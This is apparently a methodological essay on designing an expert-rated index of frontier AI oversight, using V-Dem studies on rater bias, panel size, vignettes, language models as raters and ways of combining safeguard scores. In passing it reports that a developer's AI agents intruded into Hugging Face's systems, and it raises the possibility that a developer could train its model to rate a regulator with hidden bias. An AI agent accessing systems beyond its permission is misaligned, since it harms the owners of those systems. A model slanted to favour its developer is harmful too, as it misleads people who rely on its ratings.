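Thinking about global decline made the experts significantly more negative about restaurants but not about democracy. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep a general mood from affecting their judgments in their own field.

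That may be true, but the data don't establish it. The interval for democracy includes an effect of −0.08, as large as the one for restaurants, and the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. The survey was too small to detect subtle effects reliably, with an 87 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 but only a 34 percent chance of detecting one of 0.05.

Changing the order of two questions is also a mild treatment compared with years of bad news. Nearly all these experts already believed that democracy was declining, and the survey gave them no new information. Marquardt and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point to the restaurant result as a sign that the treatment was strong enough to have an effect.

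They then compared the survey answers with the ratings the same experts had given V-Dem. For each indicator, they measured how far an expert's rating of the country had changed between 2012 and 2023, on a scale from −1 to 1. They compared experts on the same country and looked at how their ratings varied with their general views. For the indicators in V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, the results were:

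| Moving from the gloomiest to the most optimistic view of | Associated difference in the rated change |
|---|---|
| The past decade in one's own country | 0.16 |
| The past decade worldwide | 0.09 |
| The next decade worldwide | 0.05 |

The ratings followed experts' views of their own country more closely than their views of the world, as one would hope. Marquardt and colleagues also simulated how the ratings would look if experts held other views. The median predicted change was −0.03 with the experts' actual views of the past decade worldwide and 0.04 with equally strong optimism. The researchers conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most.

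A difference of 0.07 is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but so is the decline in dispute. The average change these experts had recorded on the same indicators was also −0.03. Their average view of the world was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. If pessimism caused the whole association, neutral views would have raised the average change by about 0.09 × (0.50 − 0.18), or 0.03, and the decline in this sample would have disappeared. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that pessimism caused the whole association, but it can't rule out that pessimism caused a good part of it.

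Only about 20 percent of eligible experts took part. They resembled the others in how they had rated changes in democracy and in whether their country was declining, although experts without a doctorate were less likely to take part. The team couldn't check whether nonparticipants were more pessimistic about the world, because it measured that only in the survey.

The researchers also had a stake in the answer, since five of the six had co-written the earlier defense of V-Dem. They took sensible precautions by registering most of their analyses in advance and asking Little and Meng to comment on the design. However, the registered analyses did not include the simulations, which support the claim of a minor role.

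The evidence makes a large pessimism bias in V-Dem's scores unlikely, but a small one is still possible and could matter when the trend is also small.

### What might bias AI experts

These studies all concern democracy ratings, so they can only suggest what might happen with experts on frontier AI. The closest parallel to the gloomy news about democracy would be a dramatic AI incident. After OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, experts on every country could read about it. Some may have concluded that oversight was weaker than they had thought, which might be a sensible correction. Others may have judged their own regulator more harshly although its work had not changed since June. In an index based on surveys in June and August, both reactions would have looked like a fall in oversight.

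Specific questions should limit the effect of shared mood. Knutsen and colleagues argue that mood has less influence on V-Dem's experts because they rate particular matters, such as election violence, instead of democracy as a whole. Bright Line Watch's data support this. Only 9 percent of its experts thought the United States fully or mostly met the standard of unbiased electoral districts, while 90 percent thought it kept politics out of government statistics. The public's answers varied much less between principles, as if people were working back from a general impression. The example item is also specific, so even an expert alarmed by the news has to decide whether a public body checks models and whether developers can refuse. An expert asked "How adequate is your government's oversight of AI?" could more easily answer from alarm alone.

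An index could repeat the restaurant experiment by asking half its raters about recent AI incidents before they rate their regulator and the other half afterward, but it would probably have too few raters. With five experts on each of twenty regimes, and answers that varied as much as V-Dem's, it would have only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between the two halves.

**Views about AI risk.** People who study frontier AI oversight probably worry about AI more than people who study other kinds of regulation, since worry is one reason to enter the field. Someone who expects a catastrophe may think voluntary testing is almost worthless, while someone who doesn't may think it is enough. Bright Line Watch found no such selection among V-Dem's experts, but political scientists have many reasons to study a country. The people running an index could check for different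 standards by asking specialists in fields such as drug or aviation safety to rate the same vignettes. If those specialists were consistently more lenient, that would show that the groups' standards differ, but not which standard is better.

V-Dem's domestic experts rate more harshly than its foreign ones, so patriotism doesn't seem to inflate its scores. Knutsen and colleagues also cite a study of V-Dem's corruption ratings, which found that experts who favored free markets were no more likely to rate free-market economies as less corrupt. Both findings are reassuring, but neither involved a technology race. American and Chinese experts may see their countries' AI policies as part of a contest and give their own governments the benefit of the doubt. They could just as easily be harsher on their own governments because they see the failures up close.

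Fear could also push all of a country's experts in the same direction. Crasnow notes that V-Dem keeps its experts anonymous because some governments might punish them for unfavorable ratings. Anonymity would be harder to protect in a field where only a handful of people know how an agency tests models, because an official might be able to guess who gave an unusually informed rating.

**Ties to the agencies.** Excluding an agency's former employees can make its score less accurate. Suppose Britain has five raters, three of whom once worked at AISI and overrate it by 0.5, and each rater's random error again has a standard deviation of 1. The average bias is 0.3, so the panel's typical error is $\sqrt{0.3^2+1/5}$, or 0.54. Without the three former employees, the bias disappears, but the typical error rises to $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, because only two raters remain. Excluding them would improve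 accuracy only if each overrated AISI by more than about 0.9. However, the standard error calculated from the smaller panel would be correct, while the one from the larger panel would be 0.45, which understates its typical error of 0.54.

It might be better to keep these raters, record their ties to the agency, and estimate how much higher they rate it than raters without ties do. Raters without ties may be hard to find. The estimate would also be ambiguous. Former employees might give higher ratings out of loyalty, or because they know about good work that the agency has kept secret.

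Funding could have a similar effect across countries. If one foundation supported much of the research on frontier AI policy and had also campaigned for a particular law, researchers hoping for a grant from it might hesitate to call that law useless. Companies that employ or fund experts could create pressure in the other direction. An index could ask raters to disclose their sources of income and compare ratings between raters with different sources, but this wouldn't help if they all depended on the same one.

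An index can't measure every error that experts share, but it could show how much such an error would matter. In the earlier worked example, two countries had estimates of 0.53 and 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.47, and the first had a 0.69 probability of really being ahead. If each country's experts also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, unrelated to the error of the other country's experts, that probability falls to 0.63. For it to reach 0.95, the estimates would have to be about 1.6 apart instead of 1.1.

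## Whether there are enough informed raters, human or machine

An index of frontier AI oversight might struggle to find even five informed raters. V-Dem's method works best with many experts who have followed a country for a long time, some of whom also know a second country well. Frontier AI oversight has a short history, few states do much of it, and agencies keep a good deal of their work confidential.

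### People and money

V-Dem has over 4,200 experts, according to Pemstein and colleagues, and the five or so who rate each case typically cover about 115 years. Lindberg and Medzihorsky (2020), in *Data for Politics*, recall that the team first planned to build the project in two or three years with a few research assistants, Excel spreadsheets and less than $1 million. V-Dem instead spent over $4.5 million between 2010 and 2016, not counting thousands of hours that universities paid for, and about $1 million a year after that.

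An AI index could be much smaller than V-Dem, which had over 3,200 experts in 2020 and so was spending roughly $300 a year on each. At that rate, five raters for each of twenty regimes would cost about $30,000 a year. The real figure would be higher, because even a small index needs software, survey staff and a statistician, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Who knows what the agencies do

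Most countries have little oversight of frontier AI for raters to know about. If a government has no testing agency and no law on frontier models, an expert can probably score the example item 0 without inside information. Informed raters matter most for the few regimes that test models or might be testing them in secret, such as Britain, the EU, the United States and China. Readers would also look at the scores for these regimes first.

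Experts can judge how far a legislature uses its powers because much of its work is public. An outside expert on AI can't watch a test of an unreleased model. The people who can watch one probably work at AISI or at a developer, and they may not be free to talk about it.

An index could partly avoid this problem by asking what a government would do in a hypothetical case. As Lindberg and Medzihorsky describe it, V-Dem's question on press freedom asks how likely the government is to harass a journalist who criticizes it. An expert can judge this even in a country where no journalist dares to try. An equivalent question for AI might be, "If a developer refused to submit a model for testing, how likely is it that the government would delay the release?" A lawyer who knows the agency's powers and past conduct could give a reasonable answer without having seen any test results. But this question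 measures how far a government would go in a dispute, so it can't replace the example item, which covers what the agency does now.

Expert surveys have covered some related subjects. V-Dem collects data for the Digital Society Project on topics such as online censorship, the spread of fake news and polarization on social media. Much of that is visible to anyone who uses the internet in the country being rated. Pemstein and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Clinton and Lewis that applied a similar statistical model to expert opinion about government agencies' preferences. Success on either subject would be weak evidence that outsiders can judge how thoroughly an agency tests secret models.

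V-Dem covers 91 countries back to 1789, usually with one expert per country for the whole period before 1900. An AI index could also rely on very few raters for a regime such as China's, but its intervals would be wide. If a single rater has a $\beta$ of 1, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.71, compared with 0.41 for five such raters. An estimate of 0.5 from the single rater would have a 95 percent interval from −0.89 to 1.89. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, that interval covers three of the four possible answers.

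Small panels are also sensitive to turnover. Suppose four experts answer 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the one who answered 3 takes a job at the agency and must leave the panel. The plain average falls from 1.5 to 1 although oversight hasn't changed. A measurement model reduces this effect only if it has enough data on the expert who left. Pemstein and colleagues note that indices built from several questions are less sensitive to turnover than single questions.

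Widening the panel might help. Pemstein and colleagues cite research in which including less expert raters produced better estimates than relying only on the most expert. The extra raters would reduce random error, but they couldn't add knowledge of confidential tests, and they might outvote the one person who has it.

### When panels have no raters in common

Even well-informed panels produce scores that are hard to compare if nobody has rated more than one country. Suppose a country has a true value of 0.5 and its raters have a $\beta$ of 1 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. As in the earlier example, the probabilities of the four answers are 0.07, 0.24, 0.38 and 0.31. A second country has a true value of 1.5, but its raters are stricter, with thresholds at 0, 1 and 2. The probabilities are exactly the same, because they depend only on the distance between the thresholds and the true value.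 For any shift $\delta$,

$$\Phi\big((\gamma_{r,k}+\beta_r\delta)-\beta_r(z+\delta)\big)=\Phi(\gamma_{r,k}-\beta_r z)$$

If the two panels share no raters and no cases, more answers of the same kind can't show which country has stronger oversight. Only the priors can separate strict raters from weak oversight. V-Dem's priors keep scores close to the raters' average answers when links are sparse, so the model would give these two countries nearly the same score. The credible interval widens only as much as the prior allows for differences in strictness, so it is too narrow if the real differences are larger.

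Only one to three countries in V-Dem are completely isolated, depending on the question. But most of its experts rate only one country, and many don't feel comfortable judging other countries. Pemstein and colleagues call the obstacles to getting dense overlap from ratings of real countries "insurmountable". They think their scores are at least as comparable across countries as plain averages, and often much more so, but they can't rule out comparability problems where data are sparse.

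An AI index would start with less overlap between countries' raters than V-Dem has, and each bridge coder would contribute less. Suppose an expert rates Britain and Japan once each, and each perception has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two perceptions then has an error of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. With $k$ such experts, the error of the average difference is $1.41/\sqrt{k}$, so reducing it to 0.5 takes eight people who know both countries. A V-Dem bridge coder can provide many comparisons by rating a second country through decades of change, but frontier AI doesn't have decades of history to rate.

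### Vignettes and direct comparisons

Vignettes are a cheaper way to compare standards because every expert can rate them. Suppose two panels of five rate the same $v$ vignettes, again with random errors of 1. Each panel's average rests on $5v$ ratings, so the estimated difference in strictness between the panels has an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{5v}}$$

This error is 0.37 with three vignettes and 0.18 with twelve. Three short vignettes would therefore compare the panels' standards more precisely than eight bridge coders. The real error may be smaller, since a vignette contains all the facts a rater needs. Experts also seem willing to rate vignettes. About 80 percent of V-Dem's returning experts have done so in some updates.

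The calculation assumes that experts judge their own country by the same standards they apply to an invented one. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may apply different thresholds to different countries, which their model doesn't yet handle.

V-Dem is also investigating direct comparisons, in which a rater says only which of two cases ranks higher. A common model for such answers, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a rater puts regime $i$ above regime $j$ as

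$$\Pr(i \text{ above } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_i-z_j)}}$$

If the two regimes are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the first is one unit ahead, it is 0.73. The formula contains no thresholds because a strict rater is strict about both regimes, so the strictness cancels. Pemstein and colleagues expect experts to find comparing easier than scoring, and think they may be able to rank countries they couldn't score. An American expert might not know whether Britain deserves a 1 or a 2 on the example item, but could still be confident that Britain checks models more than Brazil does.

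Comparisons alone show only relative positions, so they could stay the same if every government cut its testing by the same amount. They also can't show whether the leading regime tests every model or only a few. Comparing real regimes with vignettes would solve both problems, because the vignettes describe fixed levels of oversight. But neither method gives experts new knowledge, so an expert who hasn't heard about a country's secret testing program will rank that country too low, just as they would have scored it too low.

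### Recognizing a reliable expert

Knowing how to identify informed raters helps when they are scarce. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019), in *What makes experts reliable?*, looked for traits that predict an expert's $\beta$. They chose six V-Dem questions at random, including one on how far bodies other than the legislature oversee the executive. They estimated each expert's $\beta$ on each question and related it to the expert's background and habits, adjusting for the greater difficulty of rating some countries and years.

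Most traits made little difference. Women were about as reliable as men, and neither age nor type of employer mattered much. Living in the country didn't consistently help, and neither did rating more years or more questions. Three things did seem to matter:

- **Varied answers.** Experts whose ratings varied more were more reliable on all six questions.
- **Confidence.** Experts who reported more confidence were more reliable on five questions, though the relationship was substantial on only four.
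- **General knowledge.** Experts who called Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic were less reliable on four questions and slightly more reliable on the other two.

An AI index could also ask raters how confident they are and include a few factual questions, such as whether any British statute lets AISI demand a model. It would be harder to use varied answers as a sign of reliability. A V-Dem expert who never changes a rating over a century may not be paying attention, but even an attentive expert would give the same answer every year for an AI regime that hasn't changed since 2023.

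Reliability in this study means agreement with other experts on the same cases, after adjusting for how strictly each expert rates, so an expert who alone knows the truth can look unreliable. This matters more for rating AI oversight, where one rater may know far more than the rest, than for rating democracy, where many experts have seen the same events.

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, measured where V-Dem's experts disagree most. They took the standard deviation of the experts' raw answers to each of 54 questions for 2023 and averaged it for each country. The average was about 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark, and about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Experts disagreed more about poorer and less democratic countries. Information is probably harder to get there, although experts also have less room to disagree about countries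 near the top of a scale. The pattern might differ for frontier AI oversight, because rich democracies keep the results of model tests confidential too.

### Language models as raters

Language models could supply as many ratings as an index needs, at very little cost. Weidmann and colleagues tested this with two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. They gave each model a country's name, the year 2023, and V-Dem's question and answer scale, without documents or example ratings, and asked for a number. GPT-4o failed to answer 5 of the 9,234 questions, which covered 54 indicators in 171 countries, and Llama failed to answer 45.

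For each country, the researchers correlated a model's answers with V-Dem's scores across the 54 indicators. The average correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. The models' answers therefore partly reflected which of a country's institutions were stronger than others, but these correlations don't measure how well the models would rank countries on a single question, as the example item requires.

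GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than V-Dem on average and was too low for about 80 percent of them. Llama scored them 0.5 points higher on average and was too high for 97 percent. Both models were close to V-Dem where its experts agreed, but differed more where the experts disagreed more. They were therefore least useful for the countries where V-Dem most needs help, though V-Dem's own scores are also least certain there.

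Averaging the two models reduced the gap to about 0.1. Weidmann and colleagues consider such combinations promising, but warn that researchers need to know each model's leaning in advance. A new index wouldn't have trusted scores to learn those leanings from.

AI changes a lot in two years, so the results for newer models matter more. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test in autumn 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, and JEV, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They used 53 of the indicators and recalculated the older models' results. The last column below covers only the 877 V-Dem scores that had changed since the previous year.

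| Model | Correlation with V-Dem | Average difference from V-Dem | Exact match, all scores | Exact match, changed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |

The three newer models matched V-Dem's exact score a little more often than GPT-4o, but did about as well as it did on the changed scores. All three gave more pessimistic scores than V-Dem, so averaging them wouldn't cancel their errors as it did for GPT-4o and Llama. None is the most capable model of its time, and Denney and DiGiuseppe ran GPT-6 Luna and Qwen without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger systems may do better.

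The test was certainly cheap. At OpenAI's batch prices, getting all 9,063 ratings from GPT-6 Luna cost about 11 cents.

### Memory or judgment

A language model's ratings might match V-Dem's because the model rates countries accurately, or because its training data included V-Dem's scores. Weidmann and colleagues made the second explanation less likely by using scores that V-Dem published after the two models' training data ended. TypeSafe, OpenAI and Alibaba trained the three newer models after V-Dem published those scores, so Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that these models may partly be reproducing them from training data.

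JEV's answers matched about 56 percent of the unchanged scores but only 36 percent of the changed ones. A model could produce this pattern by remembering older scores, or by judging each case afresh if changed cases are harder because the country lies close to a threshold. Memory can't fully explain the models' answers, though. About 90 percent of V-Dem's scores had stayed the same, so copying the previous year's scores would have matched far more of them than any of the models did.

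Similar doubts apply to another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, which comes closer to ranking regimes on one quality. The models compared nearly 350,000 pairs of European parties by name, choosing the more right-wing party in each pair. The resulting scales correlated with expert placements at an average of 0.88 for JEV, 0.84 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.76 for Qwen. But JEV's placements fitted party manifestos better for parties in the expert survey than for those it left out. JEV may have memorized the survey, or it may have had less information about the other parties, most of which came from countries outside the survey.

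The first edition of an AI index would have no earlier scores that a model could have been trained on. From the second edition on, a newly trained model might repeat last year's scores and miss any changes since. The publishers could test for this by keeping some scores unpublished and checking whether models matched the published ones more closely.

Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, looked more closely at change over time. He had four models score the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, decade by decade, for about $15 in total. Changes in one model's state power scores barely correlated with changes in V-Dem's for most of the countries. This was a hard test because the V-Dem measure he used records control of territory, which hardly changes in established states. The match was better for civil society but varied widely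 between countries.

The four models agreed fairly well about when power had shifted. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.7 for both kinds of power. But as Songhori points out, models trained on overlapping text can agree on a mistake. Translating the prompts into a local language for five countries, including China, changed the scores little. However, the models often still reasoned in English, so they may not have drawn on more Chinese sources when prompted in Chinese.

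If models share mistakes, a panel of them provides less information than its size suggests, as does a panel of experts who have all read the same file. If any two models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, four equally accurate models would provide as much information as 1.4 independent raters, and adding more models could never raise that figure above 1.7.

### Reading instead of remembering

Models trained on public text have no information about tests that agencies never disclosed, and they can lack information about recent events. A model whose training ended in July 2026 would have no information about the AI Office's first formal requests unless someone gave it a document about them. It makes more sense to give models documents to score than to rely on what they learned in training.

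Denney and DiGiuseppe's results are encouraging for this kind of task. GPT-6 Luna rated sentences from 18 British party manifestos, and its average ratings for each manifesto correlated with expert placements at 0.98 on economic policy and 0.95 on social policy. Clear rules also helped. When GPT-6 Luna classified terrorist attacks from short descriptions, it recognized 48 percent of assassinations when given only the category names and 66 percent when also given the official definitions.

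The same test exposed a serious weakness in how the models handle insufficient evidence. Human coders had marked 4,328 of the 37,709 attacks as unknown type. Even with the definitions, GPT-6 Luna gave that answer for only 3 percent of these cases, and JEV and Qwen for less than 1 percent. A model that rarely reports insufficient evidence could seriously damage an index of AI oversight, because it might answer 0 where a careful scorer would write "coverage uncertain". Asking separately whether the documents contain enough evidence might help, but people would have to check the results.

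A model's stated confidence does not always reveal the problem either. On V-Dem's questions, GPT-6 Luna assigned an average probability of 91 percent to the answer it chose, but only 52 percent of those answers matched V-Dem's. JEV's probabilities were much closer to how often its answers matched. Anyone building an index that weights ratings by confidence, as V-Dem does in its prior, would first have to check each model's confidence against its accuracy.

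Songhori suggests using models for a first pass and saving experts' time for disputed cases. This could work well for statutes and published reports. Disagreement between models would be a poor way to find secret practices, though, because the models might all confidently answer 0 for a country that tests AI systems without announcing it.

A language model can also serve as a bridge coder, because it can rate every regime and every vignette, but it could distort the scores if its bias varies across countries. The measurement model could correct a constant downward bias by giving the language model higher thresholds. GPT-4o's downward bias, however, grew with the difficulty of the country. If V-Dem used it as a bridge coder, the measurement model could estimate that experts on the difficult countries were too lenient and lower those countries' scores. In an AI index, the same could happen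 to regimes that publish little.

### When a developer's model rates its regulator

An OpenAI employee would have a conflict of interest when rating the AI Office, which has demanded information from OpenAI about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI's models raise a similar concern. A developer chooses the training data and which answers to reward, so it could, deliberately or by accident, make its model rate a regulator too high or too low. The bias could go either way, because a high score could support the claim that no new laws are necessary, while a low one could make the regulator look incompetent. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that any model is biased in this way.

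Researchers could check for such bias by comparing ratings from different developers' models. If only OpenAI's model rated a regulator unusually high or low after the regulator had a dispute with OpenAI, that would be suspicious. The comparison would be less useful for detecting bias in ratings of the AI Office, because it regulates all the large developers that sell models in the EU, and they might share an interest in how it is rated. Models built by universities would make a better comparison, if they were good enough at the task.

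Developers can also change their models between editions of an index. TypeSafe, the company behind JEV, publishes no record of changes, so Denney and DiGiuseppe couldn't tell whether it had altered the model between their test dates. An index could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone could use to repeat the ratings.

The conflict matters less when people can check what the model did. If a model only finds the passage where a minister describes AISI's work, a person can read the passage and judge its relevance. But if the model produces a rating of 2 from memory, a reviewer has nothing to check.

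## Whether frontier AI oversight is one quantity

The example item covers only checks before release. To rate a whole regime, an index also needs items on incident reporting, enforcement and the regulator's technical staff, and a rule for combining them. The right rule depends on whether the items all reflect one underlying quantity or measure separate things that people choose to group together as oversight.

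### A common cause or a sum of parts

A latent variable, in the strict sense, causes the indicators used to measure it. A pupil who gets better at arithmetic does better on most kinds of sums, so scores on the different kinds rise together. A teacher can drop one sum from the test and still measure the same skill.

A decathlon score is the sum of the points an athlete earns in ten events. An athlete who improves only at the pole vault gets a higher total, and a decathlon without the pole vault would be a different competition. Fit athletes tend to do well in several events, but the score would mean the same thing if they didn't.

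The difference matters when one item doesn't correlate with the others. Such an item is probably a bad question on an arithmetic test, but it may be the most useful one in an index that consists of its parts, because no other item measures the same thing.

Frontier AI oversight seems to combine several distinct capacities that don't always rise together. Britain has skilled testers but no statutory powers, while the EU has statutory powers but has mostly used them to request information. A regime can also gain legal powers quickly without adding engineers.

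A government's worry about AI is a plausible common cause of the parts of oversight, since worried governments hire testers and also pass laws. That could justify a latent variable, but the variable would then be the worry, which is a cause of oversight and not oversight itself. V-Dem separates the two for democracy, where Coppedge and colleagues leave causes such as economic development out of their definition. One part of oversight can also replace another, as when a government that gets voluntary access to models sees less need for a statute. Across countries, that would lower the correlation between testing and legal powers, perhaps below zero.

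These problems don't arise for a single item, because five experts who answer the same specific question about the same country are all judging one thing.

### How V-Dem joins items

V-Dem uses both approaches, at different levels. It first groups questions that share a concept and joins them by Bayesian factor analysis, which assumes one common factor. Its civil society participation index, for example, joins four expert-coded questions. For country $i$ (in a given period) and question $j$,

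$$y_{ij}=a_j+b_j\,\xi_i+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad \varepsilon_{ij}\sim N(0,\omega_j^2)$$

Here $y$ is the country's score on the question, $\xi$ is the common factor, and the slope $b_j$ is how strongly the score depends on the factor. The last term is the part of the score specific to that question. V-Dem allows only positive slopes.

The slopes come from the correlations between questions. If every score has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two questions equals the product of their slopes. Suppose the first question has correlations of 0.56 with the second and 0.48 with the third, and the second and third have a correlation of 0.42. The first slope is then

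$$b_1=\sqrt{\frac{0.56\times 0.48}{0.42}}=0.8$$

and the other two are 0.7 and 0.6. The factor explains $0.8^2$, or 64 percent, of the variance of the first question. The remaining 36 percent is its uniqueness, a figure that V-Dem publishes for each question. Questions with low uniqueness have more influence on the combined score. With only two questions, V-Dem averages them instead, since one correlation can't determine two slopes.

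The scores are uncertain, so V-Dem takes 600 draws of each question's score from the measurement model and runs a separate factor analysis on each set of draws. Pemstein and colleagues keep six results from every run, or 3,600 in total. If experts disagreed about a country, its draws differ widely, and so do its results on the index. Using only the median score for each question would make the intervals too narrow.

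At the next level, V-Dem stops looking for a common factor and applies a formula. Its electoral democracy index combines elected officials ($E$), suffrage ($S$), clean elections ($C$), freedom of association ($A$) and freedom of expression ($X$), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{E}{8}+\frac{S}{8}+\frac{C}{4}+\frac{A}{4}+\frac{X}{4}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\,(E\times S\times C\times A\times X)$$

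Half of the index is a weighted average, in which a strong part can make up for a weak one. The other half is a product, which is zero if any part is zero. Coppedge and colleagues defend the product on the grounds that universal suffrage adds little if the opposition can't run for office. They defend the average by comparing Switzerland before 1971, where suffrage was restricted, with Italy under Mussolini. They regard Switzerland as less undemocratic because Swiss people without the vote could still organize, protest and read independent media.

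The official index gives its two halves equal weight because its makers had no strong reason to prefer either. The choice makes little difference to the results, since most of the parts are strongly correlated. The index has a correlation of 0.94 to 0.99 with versions that use other formulas. The weights might matter more in an AI index if Britain is strong exactly where the EU is weak.

### A few dozen regimes

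A factor analysis of frontier AI oversight would have very little data. If two items have a correlation of 0.5 across 180 countries, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.60. Across 30 regimes, it runs from 0.17 to 0.73, so the items could be weakly or strongly related.

These errors also affect the slopes. Suppose, in the example above, chance lowered the third correlation from 0.42 to 0.25, which could easily happen with 30 regimes. The formula would then give a first slope of 1.04, meaning the factor explains more than 100% of the question's variance. A Bayesian model rules out such a result, but with so little data its estimates depend heavily on its priors.

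Most regimes would also score zero on nearly everything, which can create a common factor that isn't useful. Suppose 26 of 30 regimes score 0 on both legal powers and technical staff. Of the other four, two score 3 on powers and 1 on staff, and two score 1 on powers and 3 on staff. The correlation between powers and staff is −1 among those four but +0.55 across all 30. A factor analysis of such data would mainly separate the regimes that do something from those that do nothing, which the raw scores already show. V-Dem's version couldn't represent the trade-off among the four active regimes, because two positive slopes never produce a negative correlation.

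Raters can also make oversight look more like a single quantity than it is. An expert who admires AISI may rate its staff, tests and influence all a little too high. If many experts do this for the agencies they know, the ratings will correlate more strongly than the actual parts of oversight do.

### When one safeguard is missing

A formula based on how safeguards work would be easier to defend. For example, two hypothetical regimes could be scored from 0 to 1 on testing, technical staff and ability to stop a release. The uneven regime scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the balanced one scores 0.6 on all three.

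| Rule | Uneven regime | Balanced regime |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Half average, half product | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Chance that at least one safeguard works | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The order changes with the rule. The balanced regime takes the lead once the product has more than about a fifth of the weight.

The case for multiplying the scores is that one missing safeguard can defeat the rest. To keep a dangerous model off the market, an agency has to test it, its staff have to recognize the danger, and someone has to stop the release. If the scores are the probabilities that each step succeeds, all three succeed with a probability of $0.9\times0.9\times0.1$, or about 0.08. Excellent testing does little good if the agency can't act on the results, and almost none of the evaluation bodies in Schwab and colleagues' study could.

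But safeguards can also back each other up. An employee may report a danger that the testers missed, or an incident report may reveal it after release. If any one safeguard is enough, the uneven regime fails only when all three fail, which has a probability of $0.1\times0.1\times0.9$, or about 0.01. The last row of the table uses this calculation, which assumes that safeguards fail independently. If the first two always failed together, because both relied on what the developer disclosed, the figures in that row would drop to 0.91 and 0.84.

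In practice, both patterns occur in the same regime. Preventing a harmful release requires testing, competent staff and the ability to stop the release. Incident reporting can catch problems they miss, but too late to prevent irreversible harm. Acting on a report may also require the power to withdraw the model, so a regulator without that power is weaker both before and after release.

Voluntary cooperation complicates the scoring. If British developers delay a release when AISI asks them to, their consent has the same effect as a statute for as long as it lasts. An index that multiplied its other scores by legal power would still put Britain near zero because it lacks the statute. A fairer index would score whether the government can stop a release in practice, by order or by persuasion, and separately record how easily a developer could refuse.

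That is hard to observe, and the product is very sensitive to mistakes about the weakest part. If the uneven regime's 0.1 should have been 0.3, its product rises from 0.08 to 0.24, above the balanced regime's, while its average rises only from 0.63 to 0.70. V-Dem handles this kind of uncertainty by applying its formula to 900 draws of each part and reporting the spread of the results. The spread does not include uncertainty about whether the formula is right.

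### Whether experts want the same oversight

A formula also reflects what oversight is for, and experts may not agree on that. Several surveys have asked them about related questions.

They agree most about which precautions help. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk if developers adopted them. The share who agreed depended on the risk:

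| Measure | Experts who thought it effective |
|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports and security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside limits on risk or capability that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

The experts judged each measure assuming that the law required it, developers carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. Anyone rating oversight has to check whether those assumptions are true, so this result may support an index with items on testing and incident reporting less than it appears to. Only about 8 percent of the sample came from industry.

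There is less agreement on when a government should step in. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements in September and October 2024. Thresholds here are levels of computing power, capability or risk that call for extra precautions, not the rater thresholds in a measurement model. The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify such thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that companies should report breaches. They disagreed about the role of computing power, how to set the levels and how many to have, and what else a company should do after a breach. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool.

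*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a smaller European study, found a similar pattern. It questioned 29 experts over two rounds in mid-2024, with about 20 answering each round. Eighty percent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and 84 percent thought enforcement resources important for keeping the EU's rules effective as AI changes. But only 58 percent wanted the EU to regulate computing power and other infrastructure. Forty-eight percent thought severe restrictions on larger models desirable, 24 percent thought them undesirable, and the rest were neutral. One respondent argued that concentration of power was the main risk and that a focus on safety was insufficient. With so few respondents, one or two answers can move these figures by five or ten percentage points.

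Experts also worry about different dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a three-round survey, run in late 2025, of 272 experts who could see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. For most of the 24 risks, they held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organizations) most responsible. When each expert picked the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Power centralization was next at 23.5 percent, then disinformation at 22.1 percent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 percent on average. An expert who worries about bioweapons and one who worries about corporate power could agree on every fact about AISI and still rate British oversight differently.

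Forecasts are weak evidence about these aims. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a survey of 350 foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. Asked about 2035, 46 percent expected that a few actors would still control frontier development, and 54 percent expected that dozens would be capable of it. This disagreement could affect what they want from a regulator, since powers over a handful of companies matter less if dozens of states and groups can build frontier models.

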